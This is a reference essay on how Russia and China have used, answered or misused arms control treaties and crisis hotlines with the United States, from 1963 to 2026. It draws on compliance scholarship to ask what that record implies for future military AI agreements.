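# Chinese and Russian conduct under arms control and crisis communication agreements, and what it implies for military AI

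## What it means to take an agreement seriously

Rival governments use arms control and crisis communication agreements to try to keep their military competition from ending in a war that neither side wants. The United States has made many with Moscow since 1963 and fewer with Beijing since the 1990s. Some cap the number of missiles a country may have, while others only oblige a government to announce a launch or keep a communication line open. Governments are now proposing similar agreements on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), and critics ask whether the Chinese and Russian armed forces would honour them. The obvious evidence to examine is how both countries have treated the agreements they already have.

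### The kinds of agreement

Arms control here means an agreement that limits the development, number, deployment or use of a weapon. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972, for example, froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles.

A confidence-building measure makes a state's military conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. For example, a state might invite foreign observers to an exercise that a neighbour could otherwise mistake for a threat. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that such measures are often voluntary, and easier than treaties to modify or discard. This makes them attractive to governments that distrust each other, but it also means that signing one commits a government to little.

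Hotlines and notifications both belong to this family. A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or militaries for urgent messages by text, voice or video. The first, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow, opened in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two leaders sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) calls the hotline agreement the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, although it limited no weapons, so the field uses the term more loosely than the definitions above do.

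A notification is a message in an agreed format that reports a planned or past event. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use the hotline to tell each other about activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, but SALT I did not, so each side relied on its own intelligence. Inspections are hard to negotiate because the openness that reassures a rival may also show the rival where to strike. Lamberth and Scharre make this argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

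Anyone with a good enough satellite can count missile launchers and compare the total with the treaty limit. Compliance with a hotline agreement can't be checked by counting, because the agreement requires little more than a working link. The question of whether a government "takes an agreement seriously" therefore has to be split into narrower questions before anyone can answer it.

### Four tests

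Four narrower questions can do the work of the vague one:

1. Does the state staff the channel and answer it?
2. Are its messages true?
3. Does its military behaviour change?
4. Does the arrangement survive a quarrel?

A leaders' hotline is quiet most of the time by design, so silence alone proves nothing. The test is whether someone staffs the other end and answers urgent calls. Some hotlines are agreed on but never set up. China and India reportedly agreed on one in 2010 but then disagreed about the details, and by Miller's account it was apparently still pending ten years later.

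Truthfulness is harder to judge from outside. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said over the hotline that Israel was ceasing its military action in Syria. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin replied that this information was "not borne out". Johnson may have been wrong rather than dishonest, and the person reading the message in Moscow had no easy way to tell. A state that sends a sincere threat over a hotline passes the test of truthfulness, even if the threat makes the crisis worse.

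The purpose of a weapons limit is to change what states do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts arms control as successful only when states hold back in what they develop, produce, deploy or use. It treats success as a matter of degree, since even the best agreements have some violators. The signs that a state takes a communication link seriously are harder to detect. They could include ships and aircraft keeping a safer distance, or a force ending a practice it has repeatedly had to explain.

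The Washington-Moscow hotline had run continuously for 57 years when Miller wrote, despite the two countries' quarrels. The line between North and South Korea is staffed and carries routine business every day, except when tension interrupts it. That is a serious weakness, because for a crisis line, working through periods of tension matters more than daily staffing.

### Why limits hold or collapse

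Some agreements fail for reasons that have little to do with who signed them. CNAS and Lamberth and Scharre, two versions of one argument by the same researchers, review historical attempts at arms control and group the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to how horrible or destabilising people think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether the parties can check on each other, and how many countries have to join.

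A weapon's military value matters more than any other factor in whether states will give it up. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose earlier surveys CNAS builds on, agree on this even though their lists of factors differ. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons, which they can do without, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach.

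The wording of an agreement also matters. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so it technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters, as it did on a large scale at the Second Battle of Ypres. The rules for submarines failed because they were dangerous to follow. They required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so the rules could fail even if every country had signed them in good faith.

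Another reason states comply is reciprocity, the fear that the other side will answer a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Legal form made much less difference in Lamberth and Scharre's cases, where states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings.

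Much of this evidence comes from wartime, when conditions are much harsher than in peacetime, so it applies imperfectly to hotlines and notifications. But it suggests that before treating a collapsed agreement as a sign of Chinese or Russian bad faith, one should ask whether any government in the same position would have kept it.

### Three traps in the evidence

The public record of crisis messages is thin, and Miller describes the available information about the use of the hotline as "uneven and sometimes limited". Governments often classify such messages, including the ones that worked. Historians can follow the twenty hotline messages of the 1967 war because the texts have since been released from the archives, but the messages from recent crises are usually not public. The information that does reach the public probably overrepresents failures, because an official whose call went unanswered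 has reason to complain to a reporter, while a call that calmed things down leaves no incident to report. A list of known failures therefore needs careful interpretation, but this bias is not evidence that there were many unreported successes.

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars argued that states generally comply with their treaties, and that most breaches should be managed as problems rather than punished as offences. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out this "managerial" view. On this view, governments have limited time for decisions, so they tend to follow an existing rule rather than repeatedly reconsider it. Treaties also reflect the interests of the states that negotiated them, and officials feel some obligation to obey what their state has signed. States occasionally cheat deliberately, but they usually fall short because the treaty's language is ambiguous, they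 lack the capacity to carry it out, or the large social and economic changes it requires take time.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance with treaties is high, but argued that a clean record may only show that states chose treaties that were easy to keep. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts and finds no more than in a neighbouring district with full funding, but she doesn't consider that the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn because they had less time to rehearse.

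What the board member needed was a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth": how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. They use a model of two countries that set tariffs to show why depth matters. Without a treaty, each charges 100 percent. A treaty lowers both tariffs, but each country would do better still if it kept its own tariff high while the other cut. In outline, the treaty holds only if

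G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where G is the gain from cheating once, L is the cheat's loss in each period of punishment, T is the number of such periods, and δ is a discount factor (0.95 in their example) that makes later losses count for less. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The particular numbers belong to the model. The general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, at least where each side would gain by cheating.

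Compliance with the SALT agreements is weak evidence of Soviet or American self-restraint, because the terms required little of it. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States had none under construction at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. Both sides could still add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II did require real cuts in launchers or bombers, but its terms left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent.

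Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan violated it systematically and often in secret. An Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000.

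Downs and colleagues partly concede that their argument has limits. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War were deep but had little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues are inclined to accept them as exceptions, but add that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. That caution is fair, but it also shows how hard depth is to measure, since measuring it requires guessing what states would have done without an agreement. Chayes and Chayes, who take the managerial side, also offer a decent defense of shallow agreements. They argue that a loose early agreement can lead to more serious attention to a problem, and that signing creates expectations a government must then reckon with.

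The two camps agree more than their dispute suggests. Chayes and Chayes themselves deny that anyone can measure a general rate of compliance. They ask how one should score Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. On either view, then, the percentage of promises a state has kept is of little use. It is better to ask what each promise required the state to give up. A state gives up little by keeping a hotline in working order, so doing it for decades shows very little about whether the state would give up a weapon it wants.

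The third mistake is to treat every breach as a decision by a state's leaders. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have imperfect control over their armed forces. In their example, Britain and Germany began the Second World War with some mutual restraint about bombing cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off target and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the restraint ended.

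A pilot who flies dangerously close to a foreign aircraft may be following orders, copying the habits of his unit, or showing off, and a single incident rarely shows which. A pattern across several units and years is better evidence of policy, and so is whether the leadership disciplines the pilot or gives him a medal. Governments can also exploit this uncertainty by calling a deliberate act an accident. The damage to the other side may be the same in either case.

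### The United States, China and Russia

All four tests apply to the United States as well. In the early years of SALT I, American crews put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, although the agreement forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Chayes and Chayes compare this with Soviet testing of the limits of another treaty. They also write that the Reagan administration checked its missile defence tests against its own classified rules and declared them compliant, and they doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on those terms. Henry Kissinger recalled that during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 the White House sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". Miller remarks that the hotline's creators did not have this use in mind. If American conduct fails a test on the same facts, a Chinese or Russian failure cannot by itself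 show that those governments are unusually unreliable.

China and Russia should be judged separately because they have made different promises. Moscow and Washington agreed to limit their weapons in a series of bilateral treaties from SALT I to New START, and China was party to none of them. Moscow has had a hotline with Washington since 1963. American officials considered proposing one to Beijing in 1971, but the two governments did not agree on it until 1998. Their armed forces also differ, since the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. A hidden Soviet weapons programme is no evidence about how a PLA officer will respond to a hotline call, and it is dated evidence about today's Russia because the government that ran it no longer exists.

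The question is pressing because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The channel's value will depend on whether each side answers and tells the truth.

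## Crisis lines between Washington and Moscow

The link that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 provides the longest record of whether a government answers in a crisis and whether its answers are true. Moscow answered in the crises for which documents are available. The truth of its answers is harder to establish, and the clearest documented problem is the reply it sent about Afghanistan in 1979.

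### How the 1963 link works

The negotiators chose text for the hotline, although popular culture depicts it as a red telephone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, leaders on a telephone would have relied too much on rapid translation, while typed messages gave them time to read carefully before replying. Each government wrote its messages in its own language and the recipient translated them, so American teleprinters were installed in the Kremlin and Soviet ones in the Pentagon. The main circuit was a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

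Vergun (2013), in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, interviewed Glenn Nordin, an army translator who worked at the Pentagon end of the line from 1963 to 1966. Each team had two translators, one of them an officer, and a teletype operator. They tested the line every hour with their Soviet counterparts, and both sides have continued the hourly tests since. Nordin sent passages from an American geography schoolbook to test the equipment without offending anybody. A farmer in Finland once cut the cable while ploughing. The work was light enough that the team also edited the Pentagon's daily summary of military events.

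The link gained satellite circuits in 1978, under a 1971 agreement, then fax machines in 1986 and email in 2008. None of these changes made it fit for a nuclear war. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. If they were right, the link can help leaders avoid a nuclear war but probably not end one.

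A message still has to get from the terminal to the leader. When the first serious message arrived in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. Time stamps in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* track three messages from Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin on the most dangerous morning of the Six-Day War. All times are Washington time.

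| Sent from Moscow | Reached the US terminal | Rough translation ready | President Johnson had it | Johnson's reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:00 | 9:05 | 9:39 |
| 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:00 | 10:05 | 10:58 |
| 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:40 | 11:43 | 11:58 |

Transmission took three to eight minutes, and Johnson received each message within 21 minutes of its leaving Moscow. Most of the remaining time was spent deciding what to say, as the line's designers had intended. Kosygin's second message left Moscow only five minutes after Johnson's first reply left Washington.

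### The 1967 war

Washington had used the line to pass on news of President Kennedy's assassination, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* describes Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967 as the first substantive one. Israel and its Arab neighbours had gone to war that morning. Kosygin wanted an immediate end to the fighting and asked Washington to use its influence on Israel. Johnson promised to do so in his reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

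Much of the account of the American end comes from Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House Situation Room for the exchanges. Davis wrote down Thompson's recollections the following year in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Before they would begin, the Soviets asked more than once whether the president was physically at the machine. Johnson's first message opened with "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked the Moscow operators how to address the premier and taken their answer literally. The Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

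The hotline did not guarantee quick replies. On 6 June Johnson proposed that both governments support a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime his ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for the Soviet Union's Arab allies. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal. The Soviet government lost ground because it was slow to coordinate with its own diplomats, a problem that a hotline to Washington could not fix.

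Two days later Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Moscow could have thought the United States was joining the war, so Johnson used the hotline to explain where the aircraft were going and why. Thompson called this a very successful use of the link and recalled that it had made a big impression on the Russians. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the hotline had been invented for this purpose, in testimony reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. The exchange is the best evidence on record for the hotline's value, although nobody can know what Moscow would have done without the message.

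On 10 June Kosygin threatened to act alone, with military force if necessary, unless Israel stopped its attack on Syria within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it included the word "military". Johnson sent back a calm reply, but he also answered by moving the US Sixth Fleet. McNamara had suggested turning it towards the eastern Mediterranean while Johnson was out of the room. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms said that Soviet submarines were watching the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow straight away. Johnson approved the move when he came back.

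The crisis then eased, though not only because of the hotline. Miller attributes the outcome at least partly to Israel having finished capturing the Golan Heights and being ready to stop. Johnson's assurances about Israeli restraint were also shaky. According to Thompson, the people in the Situation Room thought Israel was probably still advancing, as Kosygin said.

### The crises of 1971 and 1973

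The Nixon administration first used the line on 12 December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. Henry Kissinger remembered sending the message to keep up the pressure on Moscow. A hotline makes it easier to bypass officials who might object. In the extract from his memoirs that Time printed, Kissinger recalled that nobody from the State or Defense departments attended the meeting where the decision to send the message was made.

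The two governments already had a working private channel, so they do not seem to have used the hotline for speed. Nixon, in *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, urged haste but proposed to continue the consultations through "established confidential channels". In its reply, sent over the hotline early in the morning, Moscow said only that it was clarifying the situation in India and would report without delay. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, said they were "still in a holding pattern", according to a note to the State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*. India stopped fighting a few days later. Kissinger credited Soviet pressure on India, which he attributed to American firmness, but most other accounts fault the administration's handling of the crisis.

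During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was violating a ceasefire and trapping an Egyptian army, according to the National Security Archive's guide to the documents. But the most alarming message, his letter of 24 October, came through the Soviet embassy. In it he threatened to send in troops alone if Washington would not join him. The United States put its forces on a worldwide alert that night. The next day the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, delivered Brezhnev's next reply, also by hand, and copied it into his journal (Dobrynin, 1973, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*). Brezhnev disputed Nixon's assurance that Israel had ceased fire and wrote that Israeli aircraft had been bombing the Egyptian city of Ismailia when the assurance reached Moscow.

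By 27 October the leaders were using the hotline again, in a more cooperative tone. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon wrote of the two countries' joint effort to maintain the ceasefire. But Brezhnev had reason to doubt American good faith because, according to the National Security Archive, Kissinger had virtually given Israel permission to violate it.

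A message's channel is evidently a poor guide to how serious it is. The Soviet Union did not send its gravest threat of 1973 over the hotline, so a count of hotline messages alone would miss it. Treating every leader's letter as a hotline message, however, would greatly overstate how much the line was used.

### Afghanistan, 1979

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in large numbers in the last week of December 1979. On Thursday 27 December they overthrew President Hafizullah Amin, who was killed, and put Babrak Karmal in his place. UPI (1979) reported that President Jimmy Carter sent Brezhnev a sharp message over the hotline on Friday and had a reply by early Saturday.

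Carter (1979) called the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a clear threat to peace and urged Brezhnev to withdraw. The Soviets had told the US ambassador in Moscow on 27 December that Afghanistan's leaders had asked for the troops. Carter rejected this explanation because the same troops had just overthrown those leaders.

The Soviet leadership treated the message as urgent. The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979) shows that on 29 December the Politburo approved a reply in Brezhnev's name and ordered it sent over the direct link. Brezhnev repeated that Afghanistan had asked for help many times over almost two years, most recently on 26 December. He cited the right of collective self-defence in the UN Charter, complained about Carter's "immoderate tone", and promised to withdraw the troops once the reasons for the request no longer existed.

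The dates undermine Brezhnev's account. If Afghanistan's government made a request on 26 December, it was Amin's government, and Soviet forces removed him the next day. The requests may have been real, but Brezhnev's reply was deceptive because he gave them as the reason for an operation that destroyed the government that had made them, and because he never mentioned Amin or the coup.

Carter did not believe Brezhnev's reply. Years later he told an interviewer, "I knew that his response was not honest," according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. He misremembered part of his own message, recalling that he had asked Brezhnev about his intentions and when he would withdraw, though the published text contains neither question. But American officials were watching the airlift, and it continued after the exchange. The magazine report *My Opinion of the Russians Has Changed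 Most Drastically* (1980) describes how Carter soon asked the Senate to delay the SALT II treaty and cancelled contracts for 17 million tons of grain.

In 1979, Moscow staffed and answered the line, and a reply approved at the highest level arrived within about a day. But the reply was clearly untruthful. A government gives up almost nothing by answering, whereas a truthful answer would have required Moscow to admit to a coup.

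The hotline was not to blame for the deception, although a hotline does deliver a false statement faster. Soviet officials had given the ambassador the same story, and Carter also recalled Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko denying to his face that there were any Soviets in Ethiopia, when American intelligence could name Soviet generals there. Carter was protected because he had other ways of finding out what was happening.

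### Working-level lines in Syria and Ukraine

Officers use a deconfliction line to keep two forces in the same area from hitting each other. Unlike leaders using a hotline, they need to know where aircraft and troops are rather than what a president intends. The Syria line connected American officers at Al Udeid air base in Qatar with Russian officers at Khmeimim air base in Syria. Sources disagree about when it opened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2024) dates it to 2014, while The Independent's *Hello?* dates the link between the two bases to 2016. The line became necessary in September 2015, when Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria, where American aircraft were already flying. The two governments signed a memorandum on flight safety that October.

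The hardest known test came in February 2018. Several hundred fighters loyal to the Syrian government, including Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group, attacked a position near Khasham in eastern Syria where American special forces were working with a Kurdish-led militia. American officers called their Russian counterparts about the build-up beforehand and again during the attack. Defense Secretary James Mattis later told senators that he ordered the force destroyed after the Russian command assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. American aircraft and artillery bombarded the force for hours, and estimates of the dead vary widely.

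The deconfliction line served its purpose in that Russia's regular forces stayed out of the fight and both militaries kept answering. But it did not stop the attack, and the Russian assurance about who was on the ground was at best misleading. The officers on the call may not have known who was there, or may have meant only that Wagner was outside their chain of command. Either way, a state that fights through deniable forces has an incentive to disown them over the line, and in this case some of the disowned men were killed as a result.

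After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon opened a similar line to the Russian defence ministry in March 2022. The Independent reported that Russian officials answered the American test call. That November, US officials said they had used the line for only one call besides tests, about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Unlike in Syria, large American and Russian forces were not fighting side by side in Ukraine, so the line may have been quiet partly because there was little to sort out.

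Wider contacts between the two armed forces had meanwhile shrunk. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW that communication between the militaries, and between diplomats, had "virtually broken off", and that this made the war in Ukraine different from even the height of the Cold War. Some links still existed formally. In 2024 the Institute for Security and Technology listed the Ukraine line and a hotline between Russia's chief of the general staff and NATO's supreme commander in Europe. In February 2026 US European Command announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, which had lapsed in late 2021.

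### Warnings outside the hotlines

Washington and Moscow sent several of their most important recent warnings by telephone or through officials. In September 2022 the White House said it had privately told Moscow that any use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine would have catastrophic consequences. The following month Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The American, British and French governments publicly rejected the claim as false and said Russia might be looking for a pretext to escalate. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the Ukrainian sites Russia had named and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

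Like Brezhnev's reply, these contacts were prompt and high-level, but they conveyed a claim the evidence did not support. They were arguably still useful, because the calls alerted Western governments to Moscow's allegation and gave them a chance to reject it before anything happened. Some Russian officials may also have believed the claim. No dirty bomb went off and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but it is unclear which of the messages, if any, contributed to either outcome.

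In July 2024, incendiary parcels caught fire at cargo depots in Germany and Britain. Western officials suspected that Russian military intelligence was rehearsing attacks on aircraft bound for North America. Russia denied involvement. According to later press accounts, President Biden had senior aides warn Vladimir Putin's aides that the United States would hold Russia responsible if people died. American officials thought the plot then stopped, at least for a time, although other suspected Russian sabotage in Europe continued.

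If those accounts are right, this is the best recent evidence that a warning changed Russian behaviour. But the warning contained a threat, and it followed arrests and tighter checks on air cargo, any of which could have ended the plot. The officials who gave the warning did not know whether Putin had ordered the operation, so they could not know whether he had called it off.

### Whether hotlines prevent war

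Of the four tests at the start of this reference, Russia does well on answering messages. The 1963 link has also outlasted every quarrel, though the contacts around it have not. Russia's record on truthfulness is poor where the truth would have exposed an operation already under way, and Washington's assurances about Israel in 1967 and 1973 were not much more truthful. There is little sign that messages alone changed what either military did. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan, and in 1967 Johnson thought he should move a fleet as well as send a letter.

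Scholars have produced little that would support a firmer verdict. The Arms Control Association notes that neither government has released an official list of hotline uses, so nobody can calculate a success rate. *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline* (Shaheen 2021) reviews a literature in which many authors argue that hotlines steady a crisis by reducing misunderstanding. One of the works it discusses, by Simon and Simon, concludes that the Moscow line let leaders communicate even when they had not built personal trust. These arguments rest mostly on theory and on the same few crises.

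Better case histories would only partly solve the problem. Washington and Moscow have avoided war both in crises where they used the hotline and in crises where they did not. Governments that badly want to avoid a war are also more likely to set up a hotline and to behave cautiously, so the hotline may have contributed nothing to the peace between them. Politics can also make a link useless. Shaheen gives the example of the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when the line was in place but India's prime minister did not take a call from his Pakistani counterpart, mainly for domestic political reasons.

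## Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing

Moscow usually answered its hotline, though sometimes with falsehoods. Washington has mostly struggled to get any answer from Beijing. Chinese officials have let American calls go unanswered in some crises and openly refused them in others. But when the PLA feared an American attack in late 2020, it accepted two calls from the top American general, the second at its own request. Any explanation of Chinese conduct has to account for these two calls as well as the unanswered and refused ones.

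### How the 1998 and 2008 links work

The leaders' line dates from 1998 and connects the two presidents by telephone. Staff on one side propose a call, and the presidents speak through interpreters if both agree. The line is no use when one president doesn't want to talk, whereas the Moscow link carries text and can still deliver a message. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but about a week passed before Jiang spoke to him.

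The two defence ministries established their own line, the defence telephone link, in 2008. Neither minister can use it to call the other directly. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* describes the procedure. One capital requests a call or videoconference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply. If it agrees, the officials talk on encrypted lines. The agreement allows them to talk immediately but does not require it.

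David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link, said that Washington had pushed for it for decades. Once it existed, Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and get back to the caller, but no reply came. The staff apparently could not connect American callers to anyone with authority.

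### The failed calls

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea, about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The defence link did not exist yet, and American officials struggled to reach senior Chinese officers by phone in the first hours. The two governments settled the matter through diplomats. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance.

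A quick call would have helped most at the start, when Washington did not know what had happened to its crew. It probably would not have freed them much sooner, because faster communication would not have resolved the underlying disagreement. Beijing wanted an apology and an end to surveillance flights near its coast, and Washington had no intention of ending the flights.

In March 2009, when the defence link had been running for about a year, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the USNS Impeccable, in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke to each other about 24 hours later.

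A day is a long time to wait for a reply when ships are manoeuvring close to each other, but the 2008 agreement allows 48 hours. The PLA arguably kept its promise to reply in time, though the deadline, like the SALT limits, was easy to meet.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded by cancelling talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy, and military talks on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on subjects such as climate change and drug trafficking. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* describes the cancellations as a suspension of military communication channels, but Beijing's announcement did not mention the defence telephone link. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin still spoke with his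 Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, that November.

The link nevertheless failed in February 2023. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. Austin immediately asked for a call with Wei, who declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and that the shootdown had seriously violated international norms.

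Beijing was still communicating through diplomats, however. Air and Space Forces Magazine reported that the senior Chinese diplomat in Washington protested to the State Department and the White House on 7 February. Using diplomats fits Beijing's claim that the balloon was a civilian weather craft, since a call between defence ministers would have treated it as a military matter. American officials said the balloon was spying on sites including nuclear missile silos in Montana.

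The balloon affair is a weak test of what the PLA would do if fighting were about to start. By the time Austin called, the balloon was in the sea and no one was in danger. Washington was also cutting contacts. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had just called off a trip to Beijing. A more worrying case came some weeks earlier, when a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. That encounter could easily have ended in a collision, like the one in 2001. Austin asked to discuss it too, and the magazine counts his request among the offers to talk that China rebuffed.

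### The calls that got through

In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that China was worried about a US attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, his PLA counterpart, on 30 October to tell him that no attack was coming. The two men spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

The calls became a scandal in Washington when the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in *Peril* (2021). They reported that Milley had promised to warn Li if the United States decided to attack, and critics accused him of acting without President Donald Trump's knowledge. In September 2021, Milley told senators that the defence secretary had directed the first call and that the second was coordinated with the acting secretary's staff. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second.

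The Chinese side requested the January call on 31 December, which is the most useful detail in his testimony for judging Chinese conduct. The PLA can evidently ask to talk when it is frightened, but the conversation took place eight days after the request, on a date the Americans set. The testimony is one side's account of a call that he had good reason to defend. If it is right, the calls are the closest parallel in the US-Chinese record to Johnson's message about the USS Liberty in 1967, because each told a nervous rival what the American military was not about to do, although nobody can show that the calls prevented anything.

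Contacts lapsed after Pelosi's visit, and restoring them took well over a year. In June 2023, Yeo reported from a security conference in Singapore that Austin was still asking for a meeting (*Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'*, 2023). China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused. The United States had sanctioned him in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first.

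President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke by video that December. In April 2024 Austin spoke with Dong Jun, who had replaced Li. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) treated the call as one of many such conversations. The commanders' channel that Beijing had cancelled in 2022 resumed in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026), Paparo stressed that regular communication reduces the risk of miscalculation.

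These conversations were scheduled and took place in calm weeks. They show that the PLA was willing to talk, and commanders benefit from knowing each other before a crisis, but they provide little evidence about whether either man would answer a call during one.

The thaw was also fragile. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos, and his ministry blamed American conduct over Taiwan. It was the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). This time Beijing did not cut off all talks. The maritime safety talks had resumed in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

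### Military contacts in 2026

The second Trump administration continued the talks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia in October 2025, and defence officials held policy talks in Washington that December. Contacts became much more frequent in 2026, helped by three meetings between Trump and Xi.

| Date in 2026 | Contact | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Hegseth attends |
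| 28–29 May | Maritime safety talks in Hawaii | The two sides review how they have applied the rules for encounters |
| Around the start of September | Paparo meets General Yang Zhibin in Canada | Talks between commanders resume after two years |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington | Plans for a military memorandum and an AI incident channel |
| 2–3 November | Crisis communications working group in Washington | Discussion of additional channels and faster contact |
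| 18–20 November | Maritime safety talks in Shanghai | Agenda agreed for 2027 |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Plan to write an "action plan" for the relationship |

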